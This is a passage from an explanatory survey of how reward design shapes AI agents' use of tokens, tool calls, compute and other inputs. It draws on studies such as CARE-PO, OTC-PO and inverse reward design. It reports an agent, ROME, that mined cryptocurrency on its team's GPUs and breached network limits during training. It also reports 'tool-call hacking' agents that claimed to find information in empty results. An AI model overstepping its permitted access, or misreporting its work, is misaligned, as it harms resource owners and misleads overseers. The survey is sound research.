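R1-OneVision used about twice as many tokens as the starting model on both easy and hard problems. It was more accurate than the starting model on hard problems but less accurate on easy ones. FAST was the most accurate at both levels and used the fewest tokens, though its training data included problems from the same collection, which probably explains some of its lead. It still used 60% more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones.

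The best length penalty can differ even between two tests of the same kind. Qwen3-4B-Base did best on AIME 2024 with a penalty that kept its responses to about 6,600 tokens. On AIME 2025, the same model did better the longer its responses were, so a developer who tuned the penalty on AIME 2024 would have made the model worse at AIME 2025.

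## Tool calls and computing capacity in language-model agents

Language-model agents search the web, run code and use rented computers, and each action uses someone's money or computing capacity. An agent acts by writing a tool call, a request that other software carries out, and reads the result before it continues.

Each tool call also increases the computation needed for later steps, because its result stays in the text that the model processes on every later turn. If each result is 2,000 tokens long, the model processes 30,000 tokens of results over five calls and 110,000 over ten. Doubling the number of calls therefore nearly quadruples this processing, unless the software stores and reuses earlier computations.

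If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that reaches it with two searches gets the same reward as one that uses twelve. Another search might find something useful and doesn't lower the reward, so a cautious agent may as well make it.

### How many calls are unnecessary?

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. In 83% of the attempts, an AI judge found at least one tool call that the agent could have left out or merged with others without losing evidence for its answer. The judge classed 68% of all calls as removable.

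The problem was about as common in the 27-billion-parameter model as in the 9-billion-parameter one. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the training objective is more to blame than a lack of skill, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that. Wu (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that models often misjudge whether they need a tool. Such a model could make unnecessary calls even if its reward function penalised each call correctly.

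Many of the surplus calls earned no reward. The 9-billion-parameter model reached the limit of 20 calls per question in 15.6% of its attempts, and nearly all of those attempts ended in a wrong answer. In some of them, the agent kept repeating an earlier call. The model was more like the maize agents with free nitrogen, which gained almost nothing from the excess, than those with free water, which used it to grow more grain.

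Agents don't always overuse tools when the reward function has no explicit penalty for calls. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that could use image tools made about 0.63 calls per example early in reinforcement learning and 0.10 to 0.12 later. The researchers describe the penalty on superfluous calls as implicit. Such a penalty can arise when a tool's output sometimes misleads the model, because rewarding correct answers then discourages calling the tool.

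### Charging for each call

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* introduced OTC-PO, a method that rewards a correct answer more when the agent made fewer tool calls. Its GRPO version compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest used by any correct attempt in the same group. The researchers report up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, especially for larger models.

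Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, list OTC-PO's results for a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that could run code up to three times per maths problem. Calls per problem fell from 2.2 to 1.1 on AIME 2024 and from 2.3 to 1.1 on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both tests, a difference of one problem out of 30 on each, which could easily be chance.

Another measure used to evaluate OTC-PO is tool productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call. On AIME 2024, it rose by about 70%, from 7 correct answers in 66 calls to 6 in 33, even though the agent solved one problem fewer. An agent that hardly ever called a tool could score extremely well on this measure, so it makes sense only alongside accuracy.

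Fang and Sun wanted a charge that wouldn't discourage useful calls on hard problems. Theirs applies only to right answers, and only on questions that the model gets right more than a fifth of the time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it:

| Test | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, charge | Calls, no charge | Calls, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
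| AMC 23 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

On the school problems, the model had been running code for sums it could do itself. When Fang and Sun blocked all tools on AIME 2024, the model trained with the penalty for tool calls also scored 4.8 points higher than the one trained without it, so it seems to have learned to do more of the reasoning itself.

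GRPO can magnify a small penalty for tool calls until the penalty discourages right answers, as it does with a penalty for length. Fang and Sun therefore calculate separate advantages for accuracy and for calls, and limit the size of the second to just under that of the first, plus a small constant. If 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an accuracy advantage of 0.58. The penalty can lower this by at most about 0.51, so even the right answer with the most calls keeps a slightly positive advantage.

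Two other experiments had similar results. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a model that checks scientific claims made 0.74 calls per example with OTC-PO's efficiency term and 1.05 without it, and the term raised its accuracy on two tests by 4 to 5 points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that models trained with a charge that depends on difficulty made 18% to 25% fewer calls than with plain GRPO, and that all three models tested performed better on average.

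### A budget for each question

Ye and colleagues set the charge by how many calls a question should take. Before training, an AI judge estimated this number, the reference budget, from a recorded successful attempt. The reward is:

reward = value of the answer × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − cost))]

cost = calls ÷ reference budget + share of the necessary evidence not found

A right answer has a value of 1, and a wrong one gets partial credit, always below one third, for the evidence the agent found. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, γ sets how steeply the reward falls as calls increase, and a repeated call counts twice. With a budget of four calls, γ at 1 and all the evidence found, a right answer scores 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. A right answer never scores below 0.5 and a wrong one always does, so the agent can't gain by giving up a right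 answer to save calls.

An agent could save calls by guessing, so missing evidence also carries a penalty. A correct answer given without any calls receives the same penalty as one that used the whole budget.

The charge also depends on a tag in the prompt. Near the budget, a call costs 2.25 times as much when the user asks for low effort as when the user asks for high effort. Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes and ran OTC-PO on the same models for comparison. These are success rates and calls per question on 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs:

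| Parameters | Before this training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Both methods removed a large share of the calls without a clear loss of success. When the budget was only stated in the prompt, with no training, the 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls than before and its success rate fell to 35.4%. The comparison doesn't show that the charge raised the success rates, because Ye and colleagues did not train a version on the same questions without the charge.

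More than half of the saving at low effort came from attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit. The AI judge classified 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats, another 20% as adding no information, and the rest as necessary.

That fifth mattered more on simpler questions, where there was less to cut. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a test where most questions need two lookups, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. OTC-PO cut the 4-billion-parameter model's calls on the same test from 3.1 to 1.5, and the model's success rate fell from 66.0% to 52.0%.

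### When the agent stops calling

After about 300 training steps, the largest model trained with OTC-PO had almost stopped using tools. It made 0.01 calls per attempt, so Ye and colleagues had to use an earlier version for their comparison. The maize agents with limited information similarly learned to apply no fertiliser.

Part of the reason may be that OTC-PO's standard, the fewest calls in any right answer in the group, drops as the model makes fewer calls. One lucky guess made without any calls can set it at zero. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, they all receive the same penalty, so comparing them does not push the model to start making calls again.

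CARE-PO did not collapse at any model size. It sets a fixed budget, penalises missing evidence, and adds a recorded successful attempt to each group so that the model always has one to compare with. Ye and colleagues did not test which of these features prevented the collapse. When they removed the penalty for missing evidence from the 9-billion-parameter model's reward, its calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0 because it searched longer on questions it got wrong.

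### Calls made for show

A reward can also encourage calls that the agent has no use for. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents, which answer questions by consulting several sources. The usual reward for these agents is:

reward = λ × format + (1 − λ) × correctness of the answer

An agent earns the format score by writing its calls correctly, whether or not it uses the results. Ma and colleagues call it tool-call hacking when an agent scores well on this reward but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return.

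Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens a page and reads it. This could mean that search was the most useful tool. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which they replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. They say this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

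Ma and colleagues attribute excessive tool calls to training signals that mainly reward the act of calling. However, their printed formula doesn't reward each call separately. If two well-written calls earn the same format score as ten, the extra calls neither raise nor lower that score, and the agent may keep making them because training doesn't discourage them. Training the same agent without the format score would help distinguish between these explanations, since calls made to earn that score should become rarer.

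Their repair rewards the agent for using what it finds. After each result, the agent must say whether it was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The reward is then the average of three scores:

- The citation score is 1 for each step with valid, consistent citations and −1 for each step without, averaged over the steps.
- The sensitivity score comes from tampering with the evidence. The training software swaps a cited passage for an unrelated one and checks whether the agent becomes less likely to call the result helpful. For results the agent dismissed, it inserts a relevant-looking passage and checks for the opposite change.
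- The answer score at first favours answers that the cited passages support, and shifts towards correct answers as the agent improves.

With the same tools, this agent gave an acceptable answer to 67.2% of questions on the HotpotQA test, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. Adding a useless tool also lowered this agent's score less on a set of biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

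The new reward still does not penalise tool calls. Because the citation score is an average, ten well-cited calls earn the same score as two. An agent that makes no calls gets a citation score of zero, so the reward encourages it to make a call even when it could answer correctly without one. To discourage unnecessary calls, the reward would also need a small penalty per call.

### Charging an agent for its own decisions

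An agent uses computing time even when it calls no tools. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that turns a solar panel towards the sun. The station can't sell the electricity the controller uses to compute, so a reward for power exported should subtract it.

They tested the idea on Atari games with a deep Q-network, the type of agent that Tao and colleagues used for maize, and not on language models. An ordinary agent of this kind looks at the screen and chooses an action 12 times per second. Theirs also chooses how long to repeat the action, so it can decide as rarely as 1.5 times per second. Each decision has a price c:

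reward = change in game score (limited to between −1 and 1) − c for each decision

For each game, the price per decision, c, is the total reward of a fully trained ordinary agent divided by the number of decisions it made. At that price, an agent that played exactly like the ordinary one would score zero in total, so it has to make fewer decisions or play better to score above zero. If the ordinary agent's total reward were negative, the charge would become a bonus for every decision.

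Across 46 games, the agents averaged 3.6 decisions per second, which Orenstein and colleagues report as a 3.4-fold saving. The agents also scored higher than the ordinary agent in 75% of the games. Score changes ranged from a 30% loss to a 487% gain. In Pong, the agent decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once the ball was moving away.

Surprisingly, penalising computation improved scores. Repeating actions may help an agent to explore or to learn which action led to a reward. Both kinds of agent trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game. This does not seem to explain the gains, because they were not largest in the games with the largest savings, and an ordinary agent that decided at a slower fixed rate improved little. Since the training budgets were equal, the penalty reduced the computation used per second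 of play but not the total used in training.

Early in training, the penalty led some agents to do less. In Breakout, the agent halved its decision rate within the first million decisions, before it could play well, and raised it again once good play earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty. It could recover because it kept playing the game even when it made fewer decisions.

Orenstein and colleagues then varied the penalty per decision from a tenth to ten times its original value in three games. As the penalty approached zero, the agents returned towards 12 decisions per second. At high penalties, scores dropped in Breakout and Asterix but hardly changed in Pong, where a good strategy needs few decisions. How far decisions can be cut without lowering the score therefore depends on the game, much as the best length penalty depends on the test.

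### GPU capacity diverted to cryptocurrency mining

When one user takes up capacity on a shared computer, others have to wait. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether agents would give up places in a shared computing queue to another agent, but the agents needed the jobs they had queued, so the test doesn't measure overuse. The best-known case of an agent wasting capacity occurred during a training run.

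*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes ROME, a model that writes software and carries out other multi-step tasks. During training, ROME used some of the team's GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money through large amounts of computation. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it. It also breached the limits on its network access.

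The team learned of this from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training results. The firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

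In response, the team sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into categories and built training tasks around it. Some were ordinary jobs with a trap, such as a coding task that nudges the agent to change protected system files. They also produced example solutions that avoid the unsafe step, for use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that the team tightened the restrictions on the model. In their account of the incident, the team do not report how often the mining occurred or whether these measures stopped it.

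### Why did the agent mine?

The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. An act is instrumental if it helps to achieve a goal, but the team gives no evidence that mining raised the agent's reward. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way to get a high reward, which goes beyond what the team showed.

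If the reward didn't account for GPU time, that would explain why training didn't discourage mining, but not why the agent started. The maize agents started with heavy random doses, but a language model picking commands at random would almost never set up a mining program, so something must have made the model likely to try mining.

ROME could plausibly have learned to mine from its training text. The team collected about a million code repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums, and trained ROME on some 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour by stronger models. Any of these could have contained instructions for mining, a possibility Live Science also raises. Mining was useless for the task, which would be consistent with imitation.

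ROME may not have done the mining. According to the account, which appears in the section on preparing training data, the trouble began while the team was using several models to generate recorded attempts. But the same account also refers to reinforcement-learning records and attributes the trouble to that stage of training. If another model was responsible, ROME's reward had nothing to do with it.

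A commenter on *sfv s shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The logs don't rule this out, because the agent would have started that installation too. These data would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Mining raised the reward | Higher rewards in episodes with mining than in others on the same task, and more mining as training went on |
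| Mining made no difference to the reward | Equal rewards with and without mining, no steady rise during training, and a drop after adding a small charge for GPU time |
| Imitation of training text | Mining by the model before any reinforcement learning, and similar commands in its training data |
| Another model did it | Logs that link the mining to a different model |
| Malicious software or an attacker | Mining code inside an installed package, or payments to an account that appears in other attacks |

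Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, the model could have picked up mining from its training text and kept doing it because GPU time was free. The team reported none of these comparisons, though its logs and saved versions of the model might allow most of them.

If mining earned the agent no reward, even a small charge for GPU time would make any episode score lower with mining than without it. For this to work, the meter would have to count all the capacity the agent used, including use outside its task. The agent would also still gain from mining whenever it raised the reward by more than the charge, but the team wanted the agent never to mine.

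## Budgets, impact penalties and doubt about the stated reward

To penalise ROME for using GPU time, its developers would have had to think of GPU time before the agent misused it and decide how large the penalty should be. Designers who know which input matters but not how heavily to penalise its use can set a budget for it. If they can't list the inputs that matter, they can penalise the agent for changing its surroundings in general, or have it treat the stated reward as possibly wrong.

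### Turning a budget into a price

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions, each with a limit. The best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. On a maize field, the cost could be the nitrogen applied, with a limit of 150 kg per hectare.

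Ordinary learning methods maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method therefore builds the limit into the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (nitrogen applied − 150)

The training software updates λ, the multiplier, after each round:

new λ = old λ + step size × (nitrogen applied − 150), but never below zero

Nitrogen gets more expensive while the agent is over the limit and cheaper while it is under. Suppose nitrogen is free on the toy field, the agent starts at 200 kg, the step size is 0.01, and the agent finds the best dose for the current multiplier in every round:

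| Round | Multiplier ($/kg) | Dose (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 189 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 181 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 175 |
| 11 | 2.15 | 155 |
| 21 | 2.35 | 150 |

The multiplier settles at $2.37 per kilogram of nitrogen, which is the shadow price of the cap. At 150 kg, another kilogram of nitrogen adds 15 kg of grain, worth 15 × $0.158 = $2.37. An agent charged $2.37 per kilogram from the start would choose 150 kg without a cap.

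The shadow price also shows how much the cap costs. Raising the cap by 1 kg would add $2.37 of grain, while the nitrogen costs $0.79. The cap therefore lowers the farm's profit by about $26 a hectare in total. A designer who chose the cap to protect groundwater can compare the $2.37 with an estimate of the damage per kilogram.

With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the dose on the toy field swings between 200 and about 95 kg indefinitely. Even at 0.01, starting at 20,000 kg raises the multiplier to $198.50 after one round, and the agent then applies nothing for about 127 rounds while the multiplier falls.

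A loose cap causes a different problem. On the toy field, a 250-kg cap has a shadow price of zero because the agent gains nothing from using more than 200 kg. But when the multiplier is zero, the agent is indifferent between 200 kg and any larger dose, so it may drift back to thousands of kilograms. A small minimum price would prevent this.

### Limits for a video-game character

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with hand-picked penalties in work done at the video-game company Ubisoft. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. It also had to stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time.

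They first tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, every size was enough to make the character obey. With the lava rule added, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced a character that obeyed them all and performed well.

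Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with limits and learned multipliers, and added limits on speed and on time spent off the ground. The character obeyed all five limits but no longer reached the goal, much like a walking robot that stands still to save energy. They added a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, and it then learned to satisfy all six.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the multipliers, because the characters with five limits trained for 10 million steps and those with fixed penalties for only 3 million. Multipliers could also make learning collapse, because they kept growing when the researchers set a limit that the character couldn't meet. The researchers prevented this by making the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1.

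These limits are on how often something happens, which makes them easy to choose. Someone who wants the character in lava less than 1% of the time can set the limit at 1%. But if a rule allowed the season's fertiliser total to exceed 150 kg in 1% of seasons, a total of 20,000 kg would count the same as one of 151 kg.

### A token budget for language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, gave language models a budget for the average length of their responses. The reward for each response is:

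reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − λ × (share by which the response exceeds the budget)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a penalty multiplier λ of 0.5, a right answer earns 1 at up to 2,000 tokens, 0.75 at 3,000 and 0.5 at 4,000. The multiplier rises when the average response is over budget and falls when it is under. It is capped so that a long right answer never scores below a short wrong one.

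The textbook Lagrangian method also gives a bonus for each token by which a response falls under the budget. Liu and colleagues tried this, and responses became far too short. GRPO may have contributed because it tends to magnify small differences in reward, so lowering the multiplier hardly weakens the pressure to shorten responses until the multiplier reaches zero.

They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The averages cover four maths tests, including AIME 2024:

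| Model and training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, before | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% | 8,140 |
| DeepScaleR, GRPO without a budget | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% | 6,122 |
| DeepScaleR, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 3,976 |
| DeepSeek-derived model, before | 46.7% | 9,940 | 30.0% | 15,218 |
| DeepSeek-derived model, GRPO without a budget | 44.5% | 4,892 | 25.8% | 9,090 |
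| DeepSeek-derived model, budget of 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 | 24.2% | 5,140 |

The budget halved the length of DeepScaleR's responses with little loss in average accuracy, but accuracy on AIME, where its responses were longest, fell by four points. The other model's accuracy on AIME fell by almost six points. Training capped every response at about 4,000 tokens, which probably explains why plain GRPO also shortened responses.

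The budget applied only to the average during training, so the models could exceed it afterwards. On AIME, DeepScaleR used about twice its budget and the other model about 3.4 times its own. Liu and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, penalising only the excess lowers the reward by at most the budget divided by the maximum length. Here that is about half of the available reward, so the guarantee is weak. They say the bound is often loose.

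Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, used three budgets. Their system answers questions by collecting linked facts from a database, and it has separate multipliers for changes to the collection, steps taken and tokens selected. They argue that a single combined penalty would make it difficult to control each cost independently. After training, a user can set a cap or a price for each question without retraining. On two-step questions from the MetaQA test, its share of exact answers was 39.3 percentage points higher than that of GraphRAG, an existing method, and it took 18.6% less time. The two systems differ in many other ways, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the budgets.

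*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimising length while keeping performance above a threshold. This suits a designer who knows how good the result must be but not how much input it should take. On the toy field, for example, the smallest dose that yields 9,900 kg of grain is about 174 kg.

Constrained training is also used for purposes other than saving inputs. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work that applies it to the safety of language models and of models that control robots. The energy cap on the humanoid robot BRUCE showed that constrained training can also work outside a simulator.

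The main weakness of a budget is that someone has to name and measure the input. WOFOSTGym's caps on fertiliser and water would not limit an agent's use of labour. A token budget would probably not have stopped ROME from mining either, because a few short commands can start a program that occupies a GPU for days.

### When a price beats a cap

On the toy field, a price of $2.37 and a cap of 150 kg lead to the same dose. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman showed that a regulator with full knowledge can generally achieve the same result with either. He then asked which works better when the regulator must choose before knowing the producer's costs.

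Suppose the seasons on the toy field vary. In good seasons, each kilogram of nitrogen adds 5 kg more grain than usual, and in poor seasons it adds 5 kg less. The two are equally common, and the agent can tell them apart, but the designer has to choose one price or one cap for both. At a price of $2.37, the agent applies 167 kg in good seasons and 133 kg in poor ones. With a cap, it applies 150 kg in both.

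If every kilogram does $2.37 of harm, the price gives the right dose each time, and the cap loses an average of $6.58 a hectare. But the harm may grow with the dose, for example as nitrate in a well approaches the safe limit. The additional 17 kg in good seasons then does more damage than the 17 kg saved in poor seasons prevents. Applied to nitrogen, Weitzman's formula is:

advantage of the price = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2 × c²)

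Here σ² is the variance of the value of one more kilogram, and σ is $0.79. With each kilogram applied, that value falls by c, about 4.7 cents, and the harm done by one more kilogram rises by h. The price is better by $6.58 if h is zero, they are equally good if h equals c, and the cap is better by $6.58 if h is twice c.

The formula doesn't include the designer's uncertainty about the harm, because that uncertainty affects both methods equally. It does matter if harm and value rise and fall together. For example, the cap becomes more attractive if maize responds best to nitrogen in the seasons when most nitrate escapes.

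A cap is also safer when c is close to zero, because a small error in the price then causes a very large change in the dose. In the extreme version of the toy field, where extra nitrogen always adds a little grain, a tiny error around the threshold price can switch the dose between about 200 kg and the maximum. Weitzman likewise concluded that planners would often prefer setting quantities to setting prices, because quantities are better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

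The Lagrangian method falls between the two. It usually caps average use, so an agent trained on these varying seasons would still apply 167 kg in good ones and 133 kg in poor ones, as it would under a price. If harm rises sharply once the dose exceeds 150 kg, the designer needs a limit for every season, which software can enforce by refusing further doses. The designer could also compromise by letting the agent save unused allowance for later, but *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2019) found that, in a simple model of pollution permits, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better.

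### Penalising impact in general

An impact penalty is meant for harms that nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this reward:

reward for the task − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare against, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability measures deviation from the baseline by comparing how easily the agent can reach each possible state now with how easily it could from the baseline. It then averages the reductions in reachability.

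Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one reachable state and raises the deviation to 7/8. A simpler measure that checks only whether the agent can restore the baseline gives the maximum penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or three, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the others.

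The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant where a customer eats the dish at the end of a conveyor belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the dish was eaten. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and including delayed effects, avoided both problems.

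In a third test, an agent without a penalty pushed a box into a corner, where the box was permanently stuck. This behaviour was scored as 0 and the best behaviour as 1. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took a slightly longer route and scored close to 1. However, the researchers chose β using the true score, which a designer usually can't see. Calculating the measure exactly is also impractical beyond such small grids, because it requires comparing all pairs of states.

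### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. It loses no reward for destroying green patterns, so the damage to them is used to measure its side effects. According to the paper, impact measures needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments.

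Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took this on with attainable utility preservation. This method gives the agent some extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

reward for the task − λ × average change in the value of the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing

Gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues needed only one auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically from images the agent had collected while moving at random. The table compares the method with ordinary training:

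| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | Higher | 28% of those with ordinary training |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of that with ordinary training | 39% |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may also have guided learning. Agents given a cruder penalty, for every difference from the starting state, did less damage in the two middle tasks in the table. But they usually earned no reward in the last task, where the surroundings changed by themselves.

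The agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. At five times the standard penalty strength, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher strengths it stopped moving.

### Would an impact penalty have limited the nitrogen?

Relative reachability could have put a small price on nitrogen. An agent can't take fertiliser back out of the soil, so each 40 kg it applies rules out one of the 625 possible season totals from 0 to 24,960 kg. If the measure tracks only this total and β is $100, each 40 kg costs 16 cents, or 0.4 cents per kilogram. The best dose on the toy field would then be 199.9 kg.

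The penalty's strength, β, could vary widely without causing problems. The penalty would stop all fertilising on the toy field only if β were about $237,000, because the first kilogram of nitrogen adds $9.48 worth of grain.

But the penalty works only if the description of the world includes the nitrogen total. If it covers only the crop, 20,000 kg of nitrogen looks almost the same as 200 kg, because the simulated plants show no harm. If it also covers groundwater, the penalty would count the leaching in Florida, but there would be none to count in Zaragoza. The designer no longer has to set a price for every input but must still decide what the agent observes.

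A penalty based on the agent's future options also doesn't capture effects outside the simulated world. A farmer has to pay for fertiliser, but if the simulated supply never runs out, using it doesn't reduce the agent's future options. Similarly, a language-model agent can occupy GPUs that other people are waiting for without reducing its own options.

A task that requires large changes is even harder. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

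This balance isn't always possible. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for demolishing 100 walls and could save time worth 1 point by knocking down a neighbour's fence. To protect the fence, the penalty must exceed 1 point per structure. If walls and fences count equally, the total penalty for demolishing the walls is then more than 100 points, so the robot does nothing.

In the first remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This is difficult in practice because an impact penalty discourages changes people want as well as those they don't. A penalty for departing from a reference policy can work better on a farm if the reference is farmers' usual practice, which already includes fertilising and harvesting.

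### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. It is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may be worthless elsewhere. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent considers many possible true rewards.
2. For each one, it estimates how likely a designer with that aim would be to write the stated reward. The probability is higher if following the stated reward in the training environment would have served the aim well.
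3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a probability for each possible true reward.
4. In a new situation, it draws a sample of rewards according to these probabilities and chooses the plan that does best in the worst case.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with only dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. Crossing a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10. None of these values would have changed the robot's behaviour on the original maps, so the stated reward can't be used to tell which is right. The robot plans for the worst case and goes around the lava.

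Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulated maps to compare robots that treated the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted with robots that took it literally. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the harder version, the stated reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the robot received 50 sensor readings for each square but no label for lava. The robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often.

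Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot planned with misleading information.

The method's main weakness in unfamiliar situations is excessive caution. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiments used simple rewards, which were weighted sums of features. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is feasible on a small map but requires a lot of computation in a complex environment.

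### When the reward was already wrong in training

Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design has a more basic limitation. It assumes the stated reward is right for the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the same assumption, that the designer chose a reward that produces nearly the best behaviour in that environment. The assumption fails for the maize agents because nitrogen was free throughout their training.

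Suppose an agent on the toy field thinks that nitrogen is equally likely to be free or to cost $0.79 per kg, and that the designer could have written either price into the reward. Suppose also that the method's setting for the designer's reliability is 0.001 per dollar. If nitrogen really costs $0.79 per kg and the agent expects a reward that treats it as free to lead to 20,000 kg of use, leaving out the price would cost the designer more than $15,000. Under this model, a designer would make that mistake only about once in six million times. An agent given a reward with no nitrogen price therefore concludes that nitrogen is almost certainly free and has no reason to limit its use.

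The conclusion changes if the agent assumes the designer expected a dose of 200 kg. Leaving out the price would then cost only $7, so both prices remain about equally likely. When a reward leaves the agent indifferent between doses, its inference depends on which dose it assumes the designer expected.

Inverse reward design would help more if the problem appeared only after training. Suppose the designer tests the agent with a limit of 1 kg of nitrogen a day, or 156 kg in a season. The best policy is to apply all 156 kg whether nitrogen is free or costs $0.79, so the tests provide no evidence about the price. If the agent then moves to a farm with a limit of 160 kg a day, it should plan as if nitrogen costs $0.79 and apply 183 kg, whereas an agent that took the stated reward literally could apply tonnes.

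### Asking instead of guessing

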